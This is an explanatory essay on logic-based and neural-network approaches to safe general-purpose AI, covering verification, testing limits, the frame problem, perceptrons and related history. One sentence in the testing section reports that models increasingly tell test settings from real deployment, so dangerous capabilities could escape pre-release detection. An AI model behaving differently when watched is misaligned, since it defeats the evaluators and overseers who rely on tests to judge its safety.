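# Logic and neural networks as foundations for safe general-purpose AI

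## Rules, trained networks, and the difference between testing and proof

Researchers have built artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. In logic-based AI, people write a system's knowledge as sentences in a formal language, and the system draws conclusions from them using fixed rules of inference. The behaviour of a neural network, or connectionist system, comes from numerical weights rather than from such sentences. Training on data adjusts these weights until the outputs are good enough. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

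Most of the safety debate concerns general-purpose AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Some of those tasks are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can cause serious and perhaps irreversible harm. Logic appeals to people who worry about such failures because one logical argument can cover every case, while a test covers only the case tried. Researchers have long disputed how much of that advantage remains when the system is a large trained network. A very small example is enough to introduce the terms.

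### A controller written as rules

Suppose a vehicle has two speed sensors that each send a number between 0 and 1. When the numbers differ by more than 0.5, at least one sensor is probably broken, and the main controller must hand over to a backup.

John McCarthy (1988), one of the founders of AI, described the logical approach in a draft position paper: express the facts about the world, including the consequences of actions, as sentences of mathematical logic. The language for this needs names for things, predicates for their properties and relations, and a few fixed symbols such as & ("and"), → ("if … then") and ∀ ("for all"). The handover rule then reads:

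∀t ∀a ∀b ((First(t, a) & Second(t, b) & Apart(a, b)) → Handover(t))

In English, the rule is that for every moment t and all numbers a and b, if the first sensor reads a at t, the second reads b at t, and a and b are more than 0.5 apart, then the controller hands over at t. Suppose the sensors read 0.9 and 0.2 at noon. The system then holds three facts: First(noon, 0.9), Second(noon, 0.2) and, by arithmetic, Apart(0.9, 0.2). From these it concludes, in three steps, that the controller hands over at noon.

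1. The rule holds for all moments and numbers, so it holds for noon, 0.9 and 0.2: (First(noon, 0.9) & Second(noon, 0.2) & Apart(0.9, 0.2)) → Handover(noon).
2. Each of the three facts is given, so they hold jointly: First(noon, 0.9) & Second(noon, 0.2) & Apart(0.9, 0.2).
3. Line 2 is exactly the "if" part of line 1, so the "then" part follows: Handover(noon).

With thousands of facts and rules, this becomes a knowledge-based system. *The Logic of Knowledge Bases (Second Edition)* describes people telling such a system what it needs to know and expecting it to infer the rest, rather than programming it for specific tasks.

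The steps above are routine enough that anyone can check them one at a time. The rules they follow are also sound, meaning that no deduction, however long, leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) shows this for the standard system of first-order logic.

Soundness guarantees that conclusions follow from the premises, but not that the premises are true. If the person who typed the rule wrote 0.05 instead of 0.5, the controller would hand over far too often, even though every derivation was valid. The rules can also be incomplete. If the first sensor sends nothing, the system has no fact of the form First(noon, a), and the rule yields no conclusion. Nor does the rule imply that the controller should keep control when the readings agree, because the arrow runs in only one direction. Someone has to anticipate each such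 case and write a rule for it.

### The same controller as a network

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight, which is a positive or negative number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes input units that receive the data, output units that deliver the result, and hidden units in between. Each hidden or output unit multiplies every incoming value by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. It usually then modifies the sum, for instance by setting it to zero when it falls below a threshold.

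For the two sensors, with readings x1 and x2, two hidden units suffice:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

The weights into h1 are 1 and −1, the weights into h2 are −1 and 1, and both weights into the output y are 1. The operation max(0, ·) leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit that does this is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. With readings of 0.9 and 0.2, h1 is 0.7, h2 is 0 and y is 0.7. If the readings are swapped, h1 is 0, h2 is 0.7 and y is still 0.7. The output is therefore the absolute difference between the two readings, and the controller hands over when y exceeds 0.5.

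The hidden units are necessary. A network without them can only divide the square of possible readings with one straight line, a limit that lecture slides from Hampshire College state for single-layer networks in general. The readings that call for a handover sit in two opposite corners of the square, with the safe readings in a band between them, so no single line can separate both corners from the band.

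A person chose the weights in this example, but in practice training finds them. Training starts with random weights and a set of examples whose correct outputs are known. It runs an example through the network, compares the result with the correct output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Suppose that at some point the weight from x1 to h1 is 0.8 and the other weights are already right. For readings of 0.9 and 0.2, the network gives y = 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.52, which is 0.18 too low. A common correction multiplies the error by the value the connection carried and by a small step size, say 0.1. The weight rises by 0.1 × 0.18 × 0.9, or about 0.016, and the output rises to about 0.535. Backpropagation, the usual training method, computes a correction like this for all the weights, typically over hundreds of thousands of rounds. If training goes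 well, the network also gives good answers on inputs outside the examples.

The procedure does not produce a written handover rule. A reader can work out the rule by inspecting seven numbers (six weights and a threshold), but there is no obvious way to recover it from billions.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose training leaves the weight from x1 to h1 at 0.9999 instead of the correct value, 1. The network now misses a handover whenever the first reading exceeds the second by very slightly more than 0.5. If all pairs of readings are equally likely, that happens about once in 27,000 pairs. A tester who tries 10,000 random pairs has roughly a 69 per cent chance of seeing no failures, yet ten million uses would produce about 375 missed handovers.

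The tester does not know the true failure rate and has to infer a limit on it from a clean run, meaning a series of tests without a failure. If the system fails with probability p on each use, the chance of a clean run of n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Any higher failure rate would have produced a clean run less than one time in twenty, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula (for n above 30) to fellow surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. For 10,000 clean tests the bound is 0.0003, so ten million uses could still contain up to 3,000 failures.

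Testing is sufficient for many products. If a device may fail once in a thousand uses, 3,000 tests without a failure are enough. Aircraft control must be far more reliable. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli took a target of one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour mission and calculated that a tester would expect to wait about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, to see a single failure. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing and extrapolating the improvement did not make the method practical. For one program whose test record they examined, they estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed, and that the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. They found, however, that testing is practical for a system that acts once a day and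 can be tested ten times a second, which would need only about 1.3 years.

All of this assumes that the tests resemble actual use. The faulty network above fails only on a thin strip of readings, which random testing seldom hits. If the second sensor in real vehicles tends to break by drifting slowly downwards while the first stays high, the readings cross the strip in every such breakdown, and the failure rate measured on random pairs no longer applies. With general-purpose AI, the system under test can also cause the mismatch, and more tests of the same kind would not correct it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

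### Specification and formal verification

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets its specification in every case covered, rather than testing a sample of cases. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For the sensors, it could be that, for all x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, the controller hands over if and only if they differ by more than 0.5. Without the "only if" condition, a controller that always hands over would satisfy the specification.

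*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure. A verification program takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to verify, and returns yes or no, typically with a counterexample if the answer is no. For the faulty network, one counterexample is the pair of readings 0.9 and 0.39995. They differ by 0.50005, but y comes to 0.49996, so the controller stays in charge. With the correct weights the answer is yes, and the section on what can be proved about trained networks works through bounds for that network. An engineer who considers a miss of 0.00005 harmless can write a tolerance into the specification, since the proof checks only whether the specification is met.

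The method works on real software. The main success cited in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is seL4, a complete operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware). Its developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification. But the same paper distinguishes seL4 from most AI, because ordinary software runs on a machine whose workings the designer knows, whereas robots and similar systems act in surroundings that the designer knows only in part. The sensor proof has the same weakness. If ice causes the same error in both sensors, their readings agree and the controller keeps control, which puts the vehicle in danger even though the theorem is still true.

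Writing the specification can be even harder. Seshia and colleagues ask how one would specify a module that distinguishes people from other objects in a camera image, and they suspect that nobody can write a specification for some tasks of this sort. They propose specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for example that it must keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. This is sensible, but it makes the proof harder, because the proof must then cover everything between the camera and the brakes, as well as the behaviour of other road users.

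### The rational agent

Safety researchers have also borrowed a model from decision theory. A rational agent, in this idealised sense, has beliefs and goals and picks the action that it expects to serve the goals best. Its beliefs are probabilities and its goals are utilities, numbers that measure how good each outcome is. The expected utility of an action A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The agent chooses the action with the highest total.

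The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella becomes the right choice, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4. Anyone giving an agent goals therefore has to get the sizes of the utilities right as well as their order.

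The theory concerns how an agent should choose, and it often predicts people's actual choices badly. It also has critics as a standard for choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the theory's rivals, lists four challenges to it: infinite values, goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. Safety researchers adopted the model anyway, for reasons that date from the 2010s and are covered in a later section.

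### Three questions

Arguments about logic, neural networks and safety often conflate what a system consists of, what mathematics people use to study it, and what a guarantee is about. These three things can vary independently.

The sensor network consists of weights and contains no sentences, but its specification is a sentence of logic, and a verifier can reason about the network by logical rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), McCarthy held that a logical account helps people understand a reasoning problem even if the finished program does not reason by proving theorems. The entry adds that many AI researchers disagree and see no need for such an account, and that the products of machine learning typically have no discernible relation to logic. The expected-utility formula can also be applied regardless of how a system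 is built. A researcher can use it to describe a rule-based program, a trained network or a walker with an umbrella, but needs evidence to tell whether it describes any of them well.

*Trustworthy AI* (2020) distinguishes properties of a whole system, such as a self-driving car, from properties of the learned model inside it, such as robustness. A proof that small changes to an image never alter a network's answer does not show that the car stops in time. A guarantee can also cover just a plan the network proposes, or a single output, instead of the network itself. For example, if a network writes a mathematical proof, a proof checker can establish that the proof is correct even if no one understands how the network works. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules. Its check establishes nothing about the next proof the network writes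 or about anything else the network does.

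## Two rival designs for a thinking machine, 1958 to 2000

Logic-based AI and trained networks both date from the late 1950s. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published his account of the perceptron, a simple trainable network. That November, McCarthy told a conference in Teddington, England, about a program that would solve everyday problems by reasoning in logic. He published the plan as *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960).

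### The advice taker

McCarthy called his proposed program the advice taker. People would improve its behaviour by telling it things, and they would need little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. He saw two difficulties with machines that learn by trying out arbitrary behaviours, including behaviours stored in nerve nets. Interesting behaviours are extremely rare among the possible ones, and a change that is easy to describe in words may have no simple counterpart in the net. He compared this to a genetic blueprint in which a random alteration usually produces a wart. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already adjust the weights it gave to features of a position, but McCarthy thought that no scheme yet proposed could discover an abstract principle of the game. He argued that a program must be capable of being told such a principle before it can learn it.

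His worked example is a trip to the airport. The traveller, "I" in the formulas, sits at a desk at home, and the car is at home too. The particular facts are:

at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home)
at(home, county), at(airport, county)
walkable(home), drivable(county)
want(at(I, airport))

General rules cover the rest. One allows walking between two places within a walkable area, and another allows driving within a drivable area if the traveller is at the car. A third puts the traveller at the destination after a trip. The program then reasons roughly as follows.

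1. The desk and the car are both at home, and home is walkable. So if the traveller is at the desk, the traveller can walk to the car.
2. Home and the airport are both in the county, which is drivable, and the car is at home. So if the traveller is at the car, the traveller can drive to the airport.
3. The walk ends at the car and the drive ends at the airport, so walking and then driving leads from the desk to the airport.
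4. The traveller is at the desk and wants to be at the airport. The last rule turns this into an instruction: do(go(desk, car, walking)).

Deriving a sentence that starts with "do" makes the program act.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in *Discussion of the Paper*, said that McCarthy's proposal belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He objected, among other things, that McCarthy treated "at" as transitive, so that if A is at B and B is at C, then A is at C. On a loose reading of "at", this would imply that everything is near everything else. The objection has little effect on McCarthy's argument, because the steps above never use transitivity. McCarthy replied that "at" was only a label for the relation between a place and a larger place containing it.

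Two of Bar-Hillel's other objections were more serious. He asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would find the few relevant to a problem. McCarthy had conceded that the program's intelligence, if any, would lie in choosing the premises, but he had only sketched a method, in which the program would file facts and rules under the goals they help with and look there first. Bar-Hillel also denied that "walk to your car" follows from the premises in any serious sense. A taxi might be cheaper, or the traveller might cancel the flight, and the argument did not include the departure time or the car's speed. He expected a sound version to be many orders of magnitude more complex.

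McCarthy answered that the logic was meant to be faultless, but that nobody could guarantee the premises. He agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he thought the conceptual difficulties already arose in the small example and that solving them there would make it easy to scale up. Research over the next thirty years tested this prediction.

### The frame problem

One of the first problems was that McCarthy's premises contain no times. In step 2, the car must still be at home when the traveller reaches it, but the premise at(car, home) stays true even after the traveller has driven the car to the airport.

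McCarthy's remedy was the situation calculus, a way of writing logic in which every changeable fact is labeled with the situation in which it holds. If s is a situation and a is an action, do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in s. The example now requires At(car, home, s) before the walk and At(car, home, do(walk, s)) after it. The second formula does not follow from the first unless someone adds that walking to a car leaves the car where it is.

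According to *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first discussed the frame problem in 1969. They were trying to prove that a person could reach someone by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. The proof failed until they added a premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

Such premises, known as frame axioms, multiply quickly. For each action and each changeable fact, the system may need one sentence for when the fact is true and stays true, and another for when it is false and stays false. With A actions and F changeable facts, *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025) puts the worst case at about 2 × A × F. A system with 100 actions and 100 facts would need up to 20,000 sentences about what its actions leave unchanged, and every new action could add 200 more. Most of these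 sentences are obvious. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Brachman and Levesque, 2003) gives the example that making linguini or electing a prime minister does not change an object's colour, which a system could not conclude without the relevant axioms.

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, offered what his subtitle calls "a simple solution (sometimes)". Instead of listing what each action leaves alone, the author of the knowledge base writes one successor-state axiom for each changeable fact, covering everything that can make it true or false. Brachman and Levesque's lecture slides *Actions* (2005) give an example about broken objects. With the conditions on the action partly in English, it reads:

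Broken(x, do(a, s)) ↔ (a drops x & Fragile(x))
∨ (a explodes a bomb next to x)
∨ (Broken(x, s) & a does not repair x)

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if" and ∨ means "or". Suppose the action is a telephone call. It neither drops x nor explodes a bomb, so the first two conditions fail. It does not repair x, so x is broken after the call if and only if it was broken before. The axiom needs no clause about telephone calls to give the right answer, and the same is true for every other irrelevant action.

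The general form is

F(do(a, s)) ↔ P ∨ (F(s) & ¬N)

where ¬ means "not", P collects the conditions under which the action makes F true, and N collects the conditions under which it makes F false. The system needs one such axiom for each fact and one axiom for each action that states when the action is possible. For 100 of each, that makes 200 instead of 20,000. The count leaves out the axioms stating that differently named actions are different. There are many of these, but they all have the same form and a program can generate them.

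The saving depends on completeness, meaning that the author has listed every way in which the fact can change. If the author forgets that fire cracks vases, the system will prove that a vase survives a fire, and every step of the proof will be valid. Soutchanski adds that the solution covers only simple actions done one at a time, with definite effects and no hidden side effects, and ignores how long they take. It does not cover an action that makes a coin land either heads or tails, or events that other agents cause without the system's knowledge. Extensions of the language can deal with many of these limits, as Brachman and Levesque note, and a vehicle in traffic would need most of those extensions.

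Reiter's successor-state axioms solve the representational frame problem but not the inferential one, a distinction Thielscher (1999) draws in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*. If an action changes two facts out of 100, a program that applies the axioms directly must still work out that each of the other 98 is unchanged, and repeat this work after the next action. Thielscher's formalism describes how an action updates the whole state, so unchanged facts carry over without separate proofs.

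So the conceptual problem in small examples did have a neat solution, as McCarthy had hoped, though finding it took more than two decades. The solution did not make it easier to find all the relevant facts and causes, and Bar-Hillel's doubts about that still applied.

### Expert knowledge and common sense

Knowledge was easier to collect in narrow fields. MYCIN, a 1970s program from Stanford University, chose drugs for severe infections. Its knowledge consisted mainly of if–then rules drawn from specialists, with numbers showing how strongly the evidence supported each conclusion.

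Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases selected by a physician unfamiliar with its methods. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received formed a tenth set. Eight outside specialists then judged all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

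| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (of 10) | Treatable infections left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialists (mean of five) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but the best faculty member scored 62.5 per cent, only two ratings out of 80 behind. Ten cases are too few to rank the two, so the safer conclusion is that the program prescribed about as well as good specialists. MYCIN also used drugs sparingly, whereas the physicians who had treated the patients gave two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed one drug at most. In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of the evaluators preferred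 a combination of two drugs.

The researchers credited MYCIN's detailed knowledge and systematic approach. Once someone had entered a rare disease, it stayed in the program, whereas a doctor could forget it. Physicians could also ask the program to justify a recommendation. But people had examined the patients and written the summaries, and MYCIN had no knowledge outside its specialty. Yu and colleagues left open whether practising physicians would accept it and whether patients would benefit.

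Cyc was the largest attempt to go beyond such specialties. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to write down, by hand and in a formal language, the everyday knowledge that experts and textbooks take for granted. The idea was that with enough of this knowledge, programs would no longer fail when a question fell outside their specialty. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* describes Cyc's resources as huge and its results as rather unimpressive, and quotes a 2001 verdict that it was among the most controversial projects in the history of AI. It also observes that a store of knowledge is of little use without a mechanism for applying it to real problems. Bar-Hillel had raised a similar objection in 1958.

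### Perceptrons and the XOR problem

Rosenblatt's perceptron, by contrast, learned its behaviour from examples. In its simplest form it is a single unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Training changes the weights only after a mistake. Suppose the unit should output 1 when at least one of two inputs is 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the weights are 0.3 and 0.8. For the input (1, 0) the sum is 0.3, so the unit wrongly outputs 0. The rule then raises the weight of the active input, say from 0.3 to 0.6, and the unit now gives the right output for all four combinations of 0 and 1. The full rule also adjusts the threshold. If some combination of weights and threshold gives correct answers on all the examples, the rule is guaranteed to find one after a finite number of corrections.

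For some tasks no such setting exists. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed these limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The best-known case is "exclusive or", or XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Let the weights be w1 and w2 and the threshold θ. The four input pairs impose four conditions:

(0, 0) → 0 requires 0 ≤ θ
(1, 0) → 1 requires w1 > θ
(0, 1) → 1 requires w2 > θ
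(1, 1) → 0 requires w1 + w2 ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w1 + w2 > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w1 + w2 > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. More training cannot help, because no weights and threshold satisfy all four conditions.

In perceptrons for images, fixed detectors each took input from part of the picture and passed their results to a trainable unit. Minsky and Papert proved that such a perceptron cannot tell whether the number of active points in a picture is odd unless at least one detector takes input from the whole picture.

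A hidden layer removes the obstacle. The two-sensor network in the previous section computes XOR exactly if its readings can only be 0 or 1, giving 1 when the readings differ and 0 when they agree. Training such a network was difficult because an example gives the correct value for the output but not for a hidden unit, so the perceptron rule does not determine which hidden weights to change.

Interest in neural networks faded in the 1970s, and many histories blame Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969). Minsky gave other reasons in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990). Heuristic programs, which break a problem into smaller parts and search for solutions, improved so rapidly in the 1960s that they outclassed networks. Networks also needed more computation and memory than the machines of the time could supply.

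David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known with *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (1986), although others had worked out versions earlier. The method calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. In the sensor example, the output was 0.18 too low. The connection from h1 to the output has weight 1, so the method assigns h1 an error of 0.18. If that weight were 0.5, h1 would receive an error of only 0.09, because changes in h1 would have half the effect on the output. The other hidden unit, h2, is switched off for these readings. Slightly changing its incoming weights would not affect the output, so the method leaves them unchanged. In a deeper network, the calculation continues backwards, layer by layer.

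Training by small weight changes requires units whose output responds gradually to their input. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so a slight change in a weight usually has no effect and doesn't show whether the weight should go up or down. The 1986 networks used a smooth S-shaped curve instead. They lost the perceptron's guarantee, because training can settle on weights that give wrong answers but that no small change improves. In practice, training often worked well enough.

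### The dispute over systematic thought

Backpropagation answered the objection about XOR, but Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised another in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued that networks fail to explain a basic feature of the mind that they called systematicity. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

If thoughts are built like sentences, we should expect this. Both thoughts have the same parts and structure, so a mind that can form one can form the other. In a network, by contrast, one pattern of activity could stand for the first thought while nothing stood for the second. A designer can wire the network to handle both, but could just as easily wire it to handle only one, so being a network does not explain why the abilities go together. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might implement a system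 of symbols. In that case, they said, the explanation would lie in the symbols, and the network would be a hardware detail, like the transistors in a computer.

Paul Smolensky replied that networks can represent structure without storing sentences. In his tensor product scheme, each thing and each role is a list of numbers. Let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and let the roles be lover (0.6, 0.8) and beloved (0.8, −0.6). To put John in the role of lover, the network multiplies every number for John by every number for the role, which gives a small grid. It makes another grid for Mary as the beloved and adds the two:

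John loves Mary: [0.6, 0.8; 0.8, −0.6]
Mary loves John: [0.8, −0.6; 0.6, 0.8]

The semicolon separates the rows. To find the lover in the first grid, the network multiplies each number in a row by the matching lover number and adds the products. The first row gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The answer, (1, 0), is John. The same operation on the second grid returns Mary.

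The scheme shows that a network can keep the two thoughts apart and recover their parts. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that networks do not have to use such a scheme, so systematicity was still something the designer had put in. This is a fair reply if the question is what explains human thought. For engineers, it is more useful to ask whether training produces systematic behaviour, which experiments can address.

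In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained neural networks to translate simple commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When the test commands were a random sample of all possible commands, the best networks were more than 99 per cent correct. In another test, the networks saw the word "jump" only on its own during training, together with many combinations of other verbs, and then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". Accuracy fell to about 1 per cent. The networks had seen plenty of evidence about what "twice" means, but they did not apply it to the new verb.

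The training mattered a great deal. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a network on a long series of small tasks. The words changed meaning from task to task, so the network had to work out each new meaning from a few examples and combine it with the rest. It got fewer than 1 per cent of the "jump" commands wrong, but it failed every item in a test that required longer sequences of actions than those in training. These were small networks trained on artificial languages, so we can't infer much from their scores about how well today's large models do. The scores are still evidence against the strong claim that a network can behave systematically only if someone builds symbols into it.

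### Combining the two, and Bayesian networks

Minsky thought it was a mistake to ask which approach was better. He argued that symbolic AI was rigid because its researchers worried too much about consistency and provability when the field was too immature for either. Factory robots could assemble complicated machinery, but no robot could help with ordinary housework, because objects and activities at home vary too much to be defined precisely. Neural networks were better at recognising patterns and retrieving related knowledge, but far worse at parsing sentences, analysing causes and reasoning towards goals. He attributed these weaknesses to their uniform structure, which left them without adequate short-term memory and almost unable to do more than one thing at a time.

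Minsky also disputed the idea that a network with little built-in structure is neutral. Any design contains assumptions about which things count as similar, and similarity depends on purpose. Two armchairs of the same shape but very different weights are alike to someone who wants to sit down but different to someone who has to carry them upstairs. He therefore wanted systems that hold several kinds of representation at once, with a manager that switches to another when one stops making progress. The mechanisms he proposed were conjectures about the brain. He made a good case that each side lacked what the other had, but he was proposing a research programme rather than a tested design.

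Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) presented a third design, based on probability. McCarthy and Hayes had objected in 1969 that the information needed to attach probabilities to sentences is not ordinarily available. The number of probabilities was also a problem, since a full table for 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion entries. Pearl's Bayesian networks need far fewer. Each variable has arrows to the variables it directly influences, and the network stores only the probability of each variable given the ones that point to it. If no variable has more than three arrows coming in, 30 variables need at most 240 numbers.

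For example, suppose the vehicle's sensor A is broken with probability 0.01 and sensor B, independently, with probability 0.02. For simplicity, assume that the readings disagree exactly when at least one sensor is broken. The probability of disagreement is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0298. When the readings disagree, the probability that A is broken rises to 0.01 / 0.0298, or about 34 per cent. If a mechanic then finds that B is broken, that explains the disagreement, so the probability that A is broken falls back to 1 per cent.

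The conclusion of an ordinary rule such as "if the readings disagree, suspect A" is hard to withdraw when new evidence weakens it, because in standard logic new facts never cancel a conclusion that already follows. Programs like MYCIN could lower their confidence in a conclusion, but someone had to write rules for how the pieces of evidence interact. In a Bayesian network, those interactions follow from the laws of probability.

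Like a logical system, a Bayesian network has parts with stated meanings, and training can set its numbers from data, as in a neural network. But someone usually has to choose the variables, and exact calculation can take impractically long when many of them influence one another.

### The position by 2000

By the end of the century both camps had clear successes. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, by a chain of explicit inferences that people could check. Logic-based systems were good at problems like this, where people could state the premises exactly, and their supporters also considered them easier to inspect. Neural networks would not write notable formal proofs for many years.

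Neural networks were good at tasks for which nobody could write the premises that a logic-based system needed. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), Yann LeCun and colleagues described a network that misread fewer than 1% of the handwritten digits in a test set of 10,000. It learned from 60,000 labelled examples, so no one had to define the shape of each digit.

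## Safety researchers reject the choice and ask for transparency, 2001 to 2013

Meanwhile, a few writers had begun to ask how to build a machine more capable than its makers that would still act in their interest. The best known was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who in 2000 helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he tried to describe the design features and cognitive architecture that would make an AI benevolent.

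He did not intend to rely on either of the usual approaches. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, had already told a mailing list that both were "flat wrong". Thought would not appear by itself from manipulating symbols or from inside a network, he wrote, and people would have to program it by hand. The system he had in mind would use fast, exact algorithms the way a person uses a pocket calculator. He explained his objections more fully in two blog posts of November 2008, *The Nature of Logic* and *Logical or Connectionist AI?*

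### What logic does and what it leaves out

*The Nature of Logic* starts with a program that reads "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal" from a database and prints "Socrates is mortal". Yudkowsky argued that when someone uses such a program to save Socrates from a cup of hemlock, the program does only one small step of the thinking. Beforehand, a person has to pick out Socrates as a stable object, notice that he resembles other objects, decide that "human" is a category worth having, and type in the sentence. Afterward, a person has to connect the answer with the man holding the cup, decide that he should live, and knock the cup away.

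Logic determines which conclusions follow, but not which of them to draw first. For example, it gives no reason to ask whether Socrates is mortal just before he drinks the hemlock rather than at some other time. Bar-Hillel had raised a similar problem in 1958 when he asked how a machine would find the few relevant facts among millions.

What logic does well is preserve truth from premises to conclusions, which is the soundness described in the first section. Yudkowsky's later post *Proofs, Implications, and Models* (2012) illustrates this with a false proof. Let x and y both be 1. Then:

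1. x² = xy
2. x² − y² = xy − y²
3. (x + y)(x − y) = y(x − y)
4. x + y = y
5. 2 = 1

With the numbers filled in, line 1 reads 1 = 1, lines 2 and 3 read 0 = 0, and line 4 reads 2 = 1. The mistake must therefore be in the step from line 3 to line 4, where the proof divides both sides by x − y, which is zero. Dividing by zero can turn a true equation into a false one, so algebra does not allow it. A checker can find the fault by looking at this step alone, which is why a small program can check a very long proof.

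Engineers can prove that a computer chip multiplies every pair of 64-bit numbers correctly, even though there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, far too many to test. They describe the transistors in logic and derive the result, which can take a million steps. The method relies on transistors behaving almost exactly as the premises describe. If each step depended on a separate premise that held only 999 times in 1,000, the chance that all the premises held would be about 99 per cent for ten steps but almost zero for a million.

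Most everyday categories are less exact than transistors, and new evidence often weakens a conclusion about them, as the mechanic's finding about sensor B weakened the conclusion about sensor A. Some researchers had modified logic so that programs could withdraw such conclusions. Yudkowsky thought this went against the nature of logic, and he preferred Bayesian networks. However, the efficient exact methods he praised apply to networks without loops, and many practical problems do not have that form. His broader point does not depend on those methods. He argued that the failure of databases like the Socrates example to produce general intelligence is evidence against one use of logic, but does not show that mathematics is useless for understanding thought.

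### Two designs among many

In *Logical or Connectionist AI?* Yudkowsky complained that people who heard he worked in AI often asked whether he built neural networks or expert systems. He considered this a false choice. Supporters of neural networks, as he summarised them, argued that because logical systems had failed, intelligence must not be logical and the field needed networks. The argument works only if there are no other possibilities. He observed that a computer stops working when someone pulls out its power cord, but this does not show that a good computer should lack a processor.

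He gave examples that did not fit either category. Bayesian networks are parallel and decentralised, traits people associated with neural networks, yet researchers can derive their rules from the axioms of probability. He had also seen a video of a walking robot that learned to run in about a minute. About twenty artificial neurons controlled it, each with its own name and equation, and the builders knew how the whole system worked.

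Yudkowsky was scornful of neural networks and attributed much of their reputation to marketing. He complained that people had been selling them as a revolution for thirty years without producing real AI. He also pitied researchers who thought it was original to propose a hybrid of networks and logic, which Minsky had already recommended in 1990.

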